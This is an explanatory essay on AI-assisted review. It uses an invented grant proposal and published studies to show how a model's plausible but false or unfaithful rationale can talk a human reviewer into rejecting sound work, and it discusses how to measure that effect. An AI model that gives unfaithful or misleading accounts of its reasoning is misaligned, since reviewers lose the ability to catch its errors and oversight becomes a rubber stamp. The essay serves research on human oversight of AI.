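# When a model's convincing reasons lead a reviewer to reject a correct proposal

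## What does a reviewer do with a model's recommendation and its reasons?

In AI-assisted review, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) assesses an item, and a person makes the final decision. The item may be a grant or startup proposal, a diagnosis, a change to a program's code, a factual claim or a label on a piece of data. Organisations use this kind of review to save experts' time while keeping a human in charge. For example, *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024) describes a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Spain, in which an algorithm looks for immature research proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer.

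A language model can also write fluent reasons why an item should fail. Sometimes those reasons are wrong but convincing, and they lead the reviewer to reject a good item. Following one item through the review shows how this happens.

### One proposal, step by step

In this invented case, an agricultural institute asks for money to test whether a cheap soil sensor reduces how much water small farms use for irrigation. Twenty farms will get the sensor in the first year and another twenty in the second, so the later group serves as a comparison during the first year. The design is sound, and a panel of experts with time to read everything would fund it. That panel's judgment is the reference standard for scoring everyone else's decisions. The proposal under review is called the *candidate*.

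The model processes the text and issues a *recommendation*, its verdict on the candidate, which is to reject it. It then writes a *rationale*, the text it gives in support of that verdict: "All forty farms receive the sensor. Without a comparison group, the applicants cannot separate the effect of the device from the effect of a wet year." All forty farms do receive the sensor, and a missing comparison group would be a serious objection, of the kind a competent referee raises. But the proposal has a comparison group, because page eleven describes a staggered start, which lets farms that have the sensor be compared with farms still waiting for it.

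The *reviewer*, who makes the final decision, can follow the recommendation, with or without opening page eleven, or she can *override* it, which means deciding against it, and fund the project. Because the recommendation was wrong, funding the project would be a correct override. Following the recommendation would be a *false rejection*, which means turning down a worthy candidate. The opposite mistake, accepting an unworthy candidate, is a *false acceptance*.

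Suppose instead that her screen had shown only the word "reject". This is a *bare recommendation*, which some studies call "black-box". She might have checked the methods section for a problem, found none and funded the project, or she might have been thirty proposals behind and rejected it anyway. The rationale caused the institute to lose its grant only if she would have funded the project without it. A *persuaded false rejection* is a false rejection that the reviewer would not have made on a bare recommendation.

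### The possible outcomes

A candidate is sound or unsound, the model recommends accepting or rejecting it, and the reviewer follows or overrides that recommendation, which makes eight paths. The sensor proposal's path is in bold.

| Candidate | Model recommends | Reviewer | Result | Usual name in reliance research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accept | Follows | Correct acceptance | Appropriate reliance |
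| Sound | Accept | Overrides | False rejection | Under-reliance |
| **Sound** | **Reject** | **Follows** | **False rejection** | **Over-reliance** |
| Sound | Reject | Overrides | Correct acceptance, by a correct override | Appropriate reliance |
| Unsound | Accept | Follows | False acceptance | Over-reliance |
| Unsound | Accept | Overrides | Correct rejection, by a correct override | Appropriate reliance |
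| Unsound | Reject | Follows | Correct rejection | Appropriate reliance |
| Unsound | Reject | Overrides | False acceptance | Under-reliance |

The more familiar worry about AI advice is that a model endorses something wrong and a person accepts it, as when a chatbot's invented court case ends up in a lawyer's brief. Other people can find that kind of error because they can check what was accepted. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a grant proposal, there is no funded project to inspect.

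People also reject correct answers that the model itself proposed. A doctor may dismiss the right diagnosis because a computer suggested it. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to discount algorithmic advice, often after seeing the system err, even where it outperforms people. A good proposal was also rejected in the sensor case, but the grant reviewer trusted the model too much, while the doctor trusted it too little. Advice to trust models more would therefore help the doctor but make the reviewer's judgment worse.

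The labels in the last column come from experiments on how people use advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 such experiments and made their own eight-row table based on whether the person's first decision, the advice and the final decision were right or wrong. This coding doesn't record the direction of an error, so a wrongly rejected proposal and a wrongly funded one both count as over-reliance. An over-reliance rate from this literature may therefore include few rejections or many, and applying it to wrongful rejection requires care.

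The bold row also mixes people whom the advice changed with people who would have rejected the proposal anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, treat this as an ethical difference as well as a technical one: it matters whether the system "convinced" someone to accept wrong advice or whether that person could not have solved the case alone. Their method is to ask for a decision, show the advice and ask again. They then compute what they call relative self-reliance:

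relative self-reliance = (cases where the person starts right, gets wrong advice and stays right) ÷ (all cases where the person starts right and gets wrong advice)

If reviewers initially want to fund 50 sound proposals, the model recommends rejecting all 50, and the reviewers still want to fund 35, the score is 0.7. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants likewise made an initial decision, saw the model's advice, and then made a final decision. A funder can't calculate this score if its reviewers see the model's output alongside the proposal, because it has no record of their initial opinions.

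Even when reviewers' first opinions are known, the recommendation alone may have caused all 15 reversals. Testing this requires one group that sees only the recommendation and another that also sees the rationale. If reviewers switch to rejecting 15 of 50 proposals in the first group and 20 of 50 in the second, the rationale accounts for a net five reversals. The figure is net because a poor rationale can also prevent a reversal, when the reviewer looks for the flaw it describes and finds that it isn't there.

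### What kind of text a rationale is

Before language models, explanation tools mostly reported which parts of the input most affected a prediction. The best known are LIME and SHAP, according to the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025). LIME varies the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to what each contributes. In text, the result usually appears as highlighted words. For the sensor proposal, such a tool might shade the phrase "all forty farms" in red. The reviewer would learn that the phrase counted against the proposal, but would have to work out for herself why it did and whether it should have. These tools' scores are approximations and can misdescribe the model, but they come from measurements of its behaviour.

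A model writes its rationale the way it writes everything, one fragment of a word at a time, each fitting the text so far. Once that text includes "reject", a case for rejection is what fits. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models have no access to the internal process behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. Some systems have the model reason before it gives a verdict, so the reasons can shape the verdict, though this isn't guaranteed.

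A model's rationale may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not name what actually drove the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They noted that when a system learns to generate explanations from human-written examples, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst case. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) applies the distinction to current models and argues that a plausible rationale is evidence only that a model can generate rationales. The gap between a model's stated and actual reasons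 can be measured, at least in small open models. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared such models' accounts of what mattered with SHAP scores, and the two often disagreed.

Whether a rationale is faithful is a separate question from whether it is true. The model may have misread the staggered start and rejected the proposal for that reason, in which case the rationale is faithful but the flaw is imaginary. It may instead have marked the proposal down for clumsy English and cited the missing comparison group afterwards, which would make the rationale unfaithful as well as false. The reviewer cannot tell which happened, but it hardly matters for the funding decision, because the reviewer can check page eleven to see whether there is a comparison group.

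Jacovi and Goldberg make a related point with a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights reveal nothing about how the system works, but users would still do better with them because they could recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation. Similarly, a rationale's usefulness to a reviewer depends on whether it looks worse when the verdict is wrong.

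Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly recommend that people treat a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how it decided. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in slight tension with that recommendation.

### Automation bias and appropriate reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated verdict without checking it enough, and it occurs even when the system gives no reasons. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the idea to aviation research of the 1990s. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three-quarters of them did so, against the evidence of their own instruments, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Researchers call this an error of commission,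 and they call it an error of omission when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people never consult contradicting evidence within easy reach, as when a grant reviewer leaves page eleven unread. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and defer to the machine anyway, as when a reviewer reads the page but rejects the proposal because she assumes the system knows better. Neither form quite describes a reviewer who reads page eleven with the rationale fresh in her mind and concludes that a staggered start is not a proper comparison group. She checked the evidence and used her own judgment, but the argument distorted that judgment. Automation bias alone therefore does not cover persuaded false rejections, although the two surely overlap in practice. It is less clear whether fluent text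 makes automation bias itself more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias. It requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this bias and to disregard, override or reverse an output. The grant reviewer has that power throughout, but she has difficulty knowing when to use it.

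*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of *appropriate reliance*, which is agreeing with a system's correct recommendations and disagreeing with its incorrect ones. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the person and the system together to outperform either one alone. Under both definitions, a reviewer who follows every recommendation is not relying appropriately on even a very good model if it makes mistakes she could have caught.

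### Why researchers expected explanations to help

People initially hoped that reasons would make a model's errors visible. "Reject" on its own gives a reviewer nothing to check, but if the model has to give its reasons, she can see when they are bad and withhold agreement. In the sensor case, she would read "no comparison group", check the methods, find that there is a comparison group and discard the verdict.

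Experiments at first seemed to support this, since people given a recommendation with an explanation did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found a problem with those results when they re-examined them in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. When the AI is that much better than the person, anything that makes people defer to it more raises their score, so we can't tell from the improvement whether they were catching errors.

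Their own experiments, published at a 2021 conference, removed that advantage. Across three tasks and 1,626 participants, the AI was about as accurate as the people it advised. Two tasks asked whether a review of a beer or a book was positive, and the AI explained its answer by highlighting words or phrases. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test, with short written arguments for the recommended answer. The baseline group saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence. Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, it was 89% for the baseline group and 88% when the AI's recommended answer was also explained. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews showed the opposite pattern, with accuracy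 improving by five points when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were obvious to most people.

The explanations for the logic questions are the most similar to a language model's rationale, because one of the researchers wrote an argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones. People who saw a well-made argument for a wrong answer did worse than people who saw only that answer and a confidence score.

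Later work is mixed but leans in the same direction. Schemmer and colleagues tabulated earlier experiments and found positive, negative and null effects of explanations on appropriate reliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve people's accuracy or reduce automation bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on whether participants followed advice did not measurably depend on whether the advice was correct.

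Those findings are compatible. Suppose a model is right on 80 candidates out of 100, and explanations raise reviewers' agreement with it by five percentage points whether it is right or wrong. Reviewers then get four more decisions right and one more wrong. Average accuracy rises by three percentage points, but the extra error may well be the rejection of a sound proposal. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports some signs of this pattern among unconventional ideas.

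The early hope does hold, but only when the explanation is easier to check than the task is to do. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which online workers solved mazes with a fallible AI. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A coloured line that visibly ran through a wall did reduce it, most of all on the hardest mazes. The claim that a proposal has no comparison group is more like the turn-by-turn directions. Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, and to refute it the reviewer has to read to page eleven, which is the work the model was meant to save her.

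## How does being argued into a wrong rejection differ from a labelling error?

A *labelling error* is a model verdict that differs from the truth, whatever the reviewer then does. The model made one when it recommended rejecting the sound soil-sensor proposal, before the reviewer had even opened it. Counting labelling errors requires only the model's verdicts and the reference standard.

Nobody can count persuaded false rejections that way, because they are a property of the joint decision. They depend on the model's verdict, its rationale, the reviewer, and what the reviewer would have decided without the rationale. They usually start from a labelling error, since a model that wrongly recommends rejection also gives reasons for it. But they can also follow a correct label. Suppose the model correctly recommends funding the sensor project but adds, for balance, that twenty farms make a small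 comparison group. If the reviewer fixes on the caveat and rejects the proposal, the institute loses its grant because of the rationale, even though the model made no labelling error.

### The arithmetic with one reviewer

Three rates describe what happens to correct candidates:

- *f* is the share of them that the model wrongly recommends rejecting.
- *o* is the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers override.
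- *r* is the share of candidates with an accept recommendation that reviewers reject all the same.

false rejection rate = f(1 − o) + (1 − f)r

The term f(1 − o) covers candidates that the model rejected and the reviewer did not reinstate. The term (1 − f)r covers candidates that the model approved but the reviewer rejected. The rate f describes the model's decisions, while o and r describe the reviewers' decisions and can change with what they see on their screens. Adding, rewriting or deleting a rationale can therefore change o and r without changing f.

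Take 1,000 correct candidates and a model that wrongly condemns 100 of them (f = 0.10). All the figures below are invented.

| What reviewers see | o | r | Rejected after a reject recommendation | Rejected after an accept recommendation | Total false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare recommendations | 0.6 | 0.05 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Rationales for rejections only | 0.3 | 0.05 | 70 | 45 | 115 |
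| Rationales for all recommendations | 0.3 | 0.02 | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| Rationales for acceptances only | 0.6 | 0.02 | 40 | 18 | 58 |

Evaluating the model alone would give 90% accuracy on correct candidates in every row. Yet adding rationales for rejections raises the number of correct candidates lost from 85 to 115. To get back to 85 by improving the model alone, developers would have to cut f from 10% to about 5.4%.

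If rationales for acceptance reassure reviewers enough to bring r down to 0.02, the total is 88, and a funder that compares only totals will conclude that rationales lead to the loss of three good proposals in a thousand. The harm barely shows in the total because nine times as many correct candidates get an accept recommendation as a reject recommendation, so a fall of one percentage point in r makes up for a fall of nine in o. But the rejection rationales still account for 30 lost candidates, since the total would have been 58 with acceptance rationales alone.

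Rationales also change which candidates are lost. When reviewers see only the model's recommendations, more than half of the losses are the reviewers' own errors, and another reviewer might well have accepted those candidates. When every recommendation comes with a rationale, four-fifths of the losses are candidates that the model misjudged, and it may keep misjudging similar ones.

Something like this cancelling-out occurs in experiments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 online participants judged from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. Participants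 followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came on items where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive style did no better than the neutral one, perhaps because it put people off. The analysis does not separate wrong "fail" predictions from wrong "pass" predictions, so it supports the general mechanism but does not show how large the effect on rejections is.

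The idea that rationales for acceptance reduce r has less support. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment at MIT Solve, a competition for social-impact ventures, in which 228 people screened 48 real submissions. When GPT-4 recommended passing a submission, screeners without AI help passed it 78% of the time. Screeners who saw the recommendation passed it about 88% of the time, with or without a rationale. Not all of these submissions were worthy, so the figures only approximate r, but they suggest that the recommendation raised the pass rate and the rationale added nothing. If that holds elsewhere, a process that shows rationales for everything will end up closer to 115 than to 88.

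### Adding a second reviewer

The usual protection against one reviewer's occasional mistakes is a second reviewer. At MIT Solve, two screeners normally assess each submission independently and meet only if they disagree. For simplicity, we can assume that a proposal fails only when both reviewers reject it.

With bare recommendations, each reviewer follows the model 40% of the time on the 100 correct candidates it recommended rejecting. If two reviewers err independently, both reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of these candidates, so 16 are lost instead of the 40 a single reviewer would lose. With rationales, each reviewer follows the model 70% of the time, and two independent reviewers lose 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, or 49 candidates. The second reviewer still helps, but adding rationales roughly triples the losses with two reviewers, compared with a 75% increase with one.

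Even 49 is optimistic, because it assumes independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general formula for an AI system and its auditor that works equally well for two reviewers. If each misses an error with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

probability that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the two reviewers lose 49 candidates when ρ is 0, about 60 when ρ is 0.5, and 70 when ρ is 1, where the second reviewer saves none of them.

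A shared rationale raises ρ even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some rationales are more convincing than others and both reviewers get the same one. Suppose reviewers override 50 of the 100 rationales only 10% of the time because they are convincing, and override the other 50 half the time because they are weak. The average override rate is still 30%, but both reviewers now fail to override 81% of the convincing rationales and 25% of the weak ones, so 53 candidates are lost instead of 49. In the extreme case, where 70 rationales convince every reviewer and 30 convince none, 70 candidates are lost. In the sensor case, the sentence about the missing comparison group would probably mislead the second reviewer for the same reason that it misled the first. If each reviewer got a separately written rationale, both rationales would have to be misleading to mislead both reviewers.

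Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a decades-old software experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Some candidates are hard for everyone too, so two reviewers who see only the word "reject" will also make correlated errors, and the figure of 16 is too low as well. If ρ is 0.5 in both cases, 28 candidates are lost with bare recommendations and 60 with rationales.

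How much difficulty alone matters can be seen in Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*. They recombined human decisions from ten datasets, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines, to test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. Neither person sees the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. There was no shared text in this procedure, and no shared verdict either. The cases that fooled the AI were simply hard for people too. (The procedure still beat ordinary AI advice overall, since the AI was right in 77% of cases.)

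Direct evidence that AI advice makes people err alike is thinner and mixed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a chatbot made participants' choices converge, more so on tasks where a greater share of its arguments opposed their view. A rejection rationale is an opposing argument for any reviewer inclined to accept, but convergence in that experiment includes convergence on good answers. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 576 medical novices learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. Those who had AI help during earlier diagnoses later made fewer errors in common when they worked unaided, but that system gave probabilities and highlighted parts of the scan without writing any arguments. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found no influence of language models on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT's launch beyond a general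 movement towards the truth, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. None of the three studies measured ρ for two people reading the same case for rejection. As long as rationales vary in how convincing they are, it follows from the arithmetic that sharing one raises the correlation, but the size of the increase is a guess.

Replacing the second person with a second model may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three leading models from different companies. Each judged 91–93% of comparisons correctly, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies barely helped. The three models' average error correlation was 0.56, and the formula above gives a similar multiple for two judges with that correlation and an error rate of 8%.

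The problem also extends beyond one organisation. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports, citing experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Because human reviewers are this inconsistent, a good paper rejected at one venue has a fair chance at the next. But if both venues use the same model, the paper may meet the same objection again.

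### What the record shows, and what never comes back

When a reviewer overrides a labelling error, the log has "reject" in the model's column and "accept" in the reviewer's, so anyone who reads through the disagreements will find it. If the model instead persuades the reviewer to reject a correct proposal, both columns contain "reject", which looks like a human check that confirmed the model's work.

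Agreement between reviewers and a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate. At MIT Solve, screeners without AI help matched GPT-4's verdicts 54% of the time. Screeners who saw the verdicts matched them 73% of the time, and those who also saw rationales did so 75% of the time, although the verdicts were the same for all three groups. An organisation that started using the tool before measuring agreement would have seen only the higher figures. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking data labels, treats agreement between people and models as ambiguous because a correct label and a shared bias can both produce it. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that a record of two final judgments can hide whether the parties made the same error separately or one copied the other. To distinguish these cases, an organisation has to record each party's first judgment and when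 each party saw the other's.

Later outcomes don't correct a wrong rejection either. A bank that lends to a bad borrower finds out when the borrower defaults, but a bank that turns down a good borrower never sees whether the loan would have been repaid. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because the outcome is visible only for the candidates that somebody accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives loans, admissions and bail as examples. A judge can learn whether a released defendant reoffends, but not whether a detained one would have. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a closely related problem in medicine that has an older name, *verification bias*. It arises when only some patients have the definitive test, so estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy are based on an unrepresentative group.

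*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, the truth about a rejected candidate exists but stays hidden. A tumour that a doctor wrongly ruled out is still there and may be found later. In the other, the outcome exists only if the candidate is accepted. If nobody funds the sensor trial, there is no result, and the most anyone can do is ask a panel of experts whether the proposal deserved money.

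The feedback that does arrive can be misleading. Suppose the funder also receives 1,000 unsound proposals alongside the 1,000 sound ones, and the model correctly recommends rejecting 900 of the unsound ones. With bare recommendations, reviewers wrongly override 180 of those verdicts. With rationales for rejections, they override only 90, because good arguments against bad proposals are persuasive too. Suppose reviewers also accept another 80 unsound proposals on the model's advice in both cases. With bare recommendations, the funder accepts 915 sound proposals and 260 unsound ones, and 78% of its projects succeed. With rationales, it accepts 885 sound proposals and 170 unsound ones, and 84% succeed. The funder may well prefer the second result, but it cannot see the 30 additional sound proposals it lost, so it cannot judge whether the higher success rate was worth losing them.

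The two failures compare as follows.

| | Labelling error | Persuaded false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Where the error sits | In the model's verdict | In the reviewer's decision after reading the rationale |
| How to detect it | Compare the model's verdicts with the reference standard | Compare reviewers who see the rationale with reviewers who see only the verdict, on candidates known to be correct |
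| Does human review dilute it? | Yes: every correct override removes one | It arises in human review, and more reviewers with the same text dilute it less than independent ones would |
| What the record shows | A disagreement, if the reviewer overrode it | Agreement between model and reviewer |
| Does feedback arrive? | Yes, whenever someone runs the model on cases with known answers | Seldom, unless someone follows up rejected candidates |
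| Which remedy applies | A more accurate model, or a stricter threshold for recommending rejection | A change in what reviewers see, or in when they see it |

f is partly a policy choice, because it depends on the threshold for passing a submission. At MIT Solve, Lane and colleagues required a confidence score of at least 75% on each criterion before GPT-4 would recommend a pass. They call that figure somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. A lower threshold would have produced fewer reject recommendations, and so fewer wrong ones, but it would not have made the remaining ones easier to resist. Hiding the rationales does not correct any labelling errors. An organisation can find both kinds of failure by auditing its rejected candidates, but it won't know which remedy it needs unless it also varies what reviewers see.

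### Three conditions

Distinguishing the two errors requires an experiment in which three groups of reviewers judge the same candidates: one without a model, one with only the model's recommendations, and one with its recommendations and rationales. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 100 correct candidates, and the groups reject 25, 40 and 70 of them respectively. Reviewers would then have wrongly rejected 25 without the model, and its recommendations would add 15 wrong rejections and its rationales another 30.

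Many studies have only two of these groups. A comparison of no model with the full output would give an increase of 45, and a careless reader would blame all of it on persuasion, although a third of it comes from the bare word "reject". (What that word does to reviewers by itself is a subject of its own.)

An experiment without a no-model group can still measure the effect of the text, but it can't show whether the text moved people away from their own judgment or back towards it. People sometimes discount a verdict that comes without reasons. Suppose unaided reviewers reject 40 of the candidates the model rejected, reviewers irritated by an unexplained "reject" turn down only 25, and reviewers who read a rationale turn down 40. The text has added 15 rejections, but reviewers do no worse than they would have without a model. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues has this limitation because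 everyone in it saw a prediction.

The MIT Solve experiment compared screeners who worked unaided, saw only GPT-4's recommendations, or saw its recommendations with rationales. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on subjective grounds, such as its overall quality, unaided screeners failed it 24% of the time. Recommendations alone raised that rate by 20.3 percentage points, and recommendations with rationales raised it by 31.8, so the rationales added 11.5 points. These figures include submissions that deserved to fail, so they measure persuasion towards rejection in general. Measuring persuasion towards *false* rejection requires the same comparison on only the submissions that deserved to pass, identified by a reference standard that doesn't come from the reviewers or the model.

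The comparison requires identical verdicts in both groups that use the model; otherwise f will change along with the text. Asking a model to argue more persuasively can change its answer. Marusich and colleagues found that their prompts for different styles produced the same predictions on 56 of 58 items in one task and 55 of 58 in the other, and they drew their test items only from the consistent ones.

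The group without a model must also have no model involved at all, which rules out using cases in which the model abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians who learned that a model had withheld its prediction did not behave as if there were no model, so the abstention itself seemed to influence them.

It may help to add a group that sees a verdict with filler text. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used such a control, and its results suggested that explanations of forecasts raised confidence because text was present, whatever it said. The judges in that study were language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people. If people react the same way, the remedy would have to be something other than better arguments, since any paragraph would have the same effect.

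### Borderline cases

Suppose a reviewer would have turned down the sensor proposal on seeing the word "reject" alone. She reads the rationale, finds it persuasive and copies the sentence about the comparison group into her letter to the applicants. The rationale now appears in the file as the reason for the decision, but it didn't change the outcome, so this is a false rejection and not a persuaded one. Conversely, a reviewer whom the rationale did sway may sincerely report that she noticed the problem herself. What reviewers write or remember is therefore poor evidence of persuasion. A randomised comparison can establish that rationales caused a net loss of 30 candidates, but it can't identify any of them.

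Recording a reviewer's first judgment helps show whether a wrong rejection came from persuasion or a labelling error. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded first judgments and found that people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. Among participants without AI experience who read text explanations, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so they switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Some of those switches may have been due to the AI's answer alone rather than its explanation.

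Reviewers' ordinary error rate is also a poor substitute for the missing baseline. Berger and colleagues found that people tend to struggle where the AI does, so reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of good candidates in general will probably reject more than 5% of the good candidates that the model marked as bad. The baseline has to come from the same candidates. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) does this in its measure of whether rationales expose errors, by sorting items according to whether raters judged them correctly without the rationale.

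When two reviewers meet to settle disagreements, a rationale can also cause a wrong rejection without directly changing either reviewer's mind. It may make a reviewer who would have rejected the proposal anyway surer of her decision and better able to defend it, and she may then talk her colleague out of accepting the proposal. An experiment that records only individual decisions would miss this.

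Some tools list a candidate's weaknesses and leave the verdict to the reviewer, and their critiques are harder to classify. Such a tool makes no recommendation, so it cannot make a labelling error and f is undefined for it, although any statement in the list may be false. There is also no bare recommendation to compare the critique with. An experimenter could still compare reviewers who see the critique with reviewers who see nothing, but the difference would combine the effect of the arguments with the effect of the verdict that reviewers infer from them. To separate these effects, the experimenter could ask other people which verdict the critique implies and show only that verdict to another group of reviewers.

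How a model's criticisms affect reviewers depends heavily on what they know about the tool. If it lists three weaknesses for every proposal, even excellent ones, the presence of a list doesn't indicate quality, and a reviewer who knows this can concentrate on whether the weaknesses are real. One who doesn't may read the list as a recommendation to reject. If she rejects a good proposal as a result, the model has argued her into a mistake without ever giving a wrong label.

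## What do reviewers miss when a wrong label comes with no reasons?

A reviewer may turn down the soil-sensor proposal after seeing only the word "reject". To judge how much harm rationales do, we need to know how many wrong verdicts reviewers miss when they see no rationale.

### Harsh marks in Greek schools

The most direct recent evidence on wrong negative verdicts comes from school grading. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working Greek teachers a piece of student work in their own subject with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so it deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system. They randomly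 assigned each teacher to one of the four combinations. The teachers then entered their own mark.

The teachers got no reason for the recommended mark of 5. They did get a bullet list stating whether each of the five answers was correct. This list contradicted the mark, and the recommendation was unusually easy to check because a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting.

The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair mark. The gap was 3 points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged and 0 for a teacher who fully corrected it.

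| Version | Fair mark | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, is adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other factors. Without adjustment, the difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are small on a ten-point scale.

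Teachers left larger gaps after lenient marks than after harsh ones, regardless of who had supposedly given them. The extra deference to the AI appeared only with harsh marks. The table alone would leave that difference in doubt, because the interval for lenient marks is wide enough to include an equally large AI effect. The evidence for a real difference comes from an analysis that pools both versions, in which the effect of the AI label depended significantly on whether the mark was harsh.

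The finding also depends on splitting the teachers by version. If the two versions count equally, the average gap is about 1.66 points for a colleague's mark and 1.70 for an AI's, which is almost the same. The researchers preregistered the experiment, but the public part of the registry entry, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), describes a plan for 600 teachers in two groups, human and AI, and does not mention harsh and lenient marks. They may have planned the split in a part of the record that is not public, but a reader can't confirm that, so the asymmetry is worth replicating before anyone bases policy on it.

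The gap of 1.38 points after a colleague's harsh mark matters at least as much for the baseline. These teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, yet on average they still corrected only about half of a three-point error. Some may have thought the work was worth less than 8. Others probably stayed close to the 5 because it was the first number they saw, which psychologists call *anchoring*. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no group graded the same work without seeing a mark. It measures how much the word "AI" adds to the effect of a wrong mark, but not how much effect the mark has on its own.

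A low mark is also not quite the same as a rejection. The researchers did not test marks near a pass–fail threshold, where a shift of a few tenths of a point could fail a student who should have passed. A student whose work deserves 8 and gets 6.5 still loses 1.5 points, but we can't tell from the study how many candidates an organisation would turn down because of similar errors.

### Did teachers think the AI was competent?

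After grading, the teachers rated whoever had given the first mark on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasoning behind it. Goulas and colleagues then estimated how much of the AI effect on harsh marks each rating explained. They attribute about 73% of it to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility (how accountable the grader seemed). These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. On their account, teachers take strictness as a sign of competence, so they hesitate to raise a strict grader's marks.

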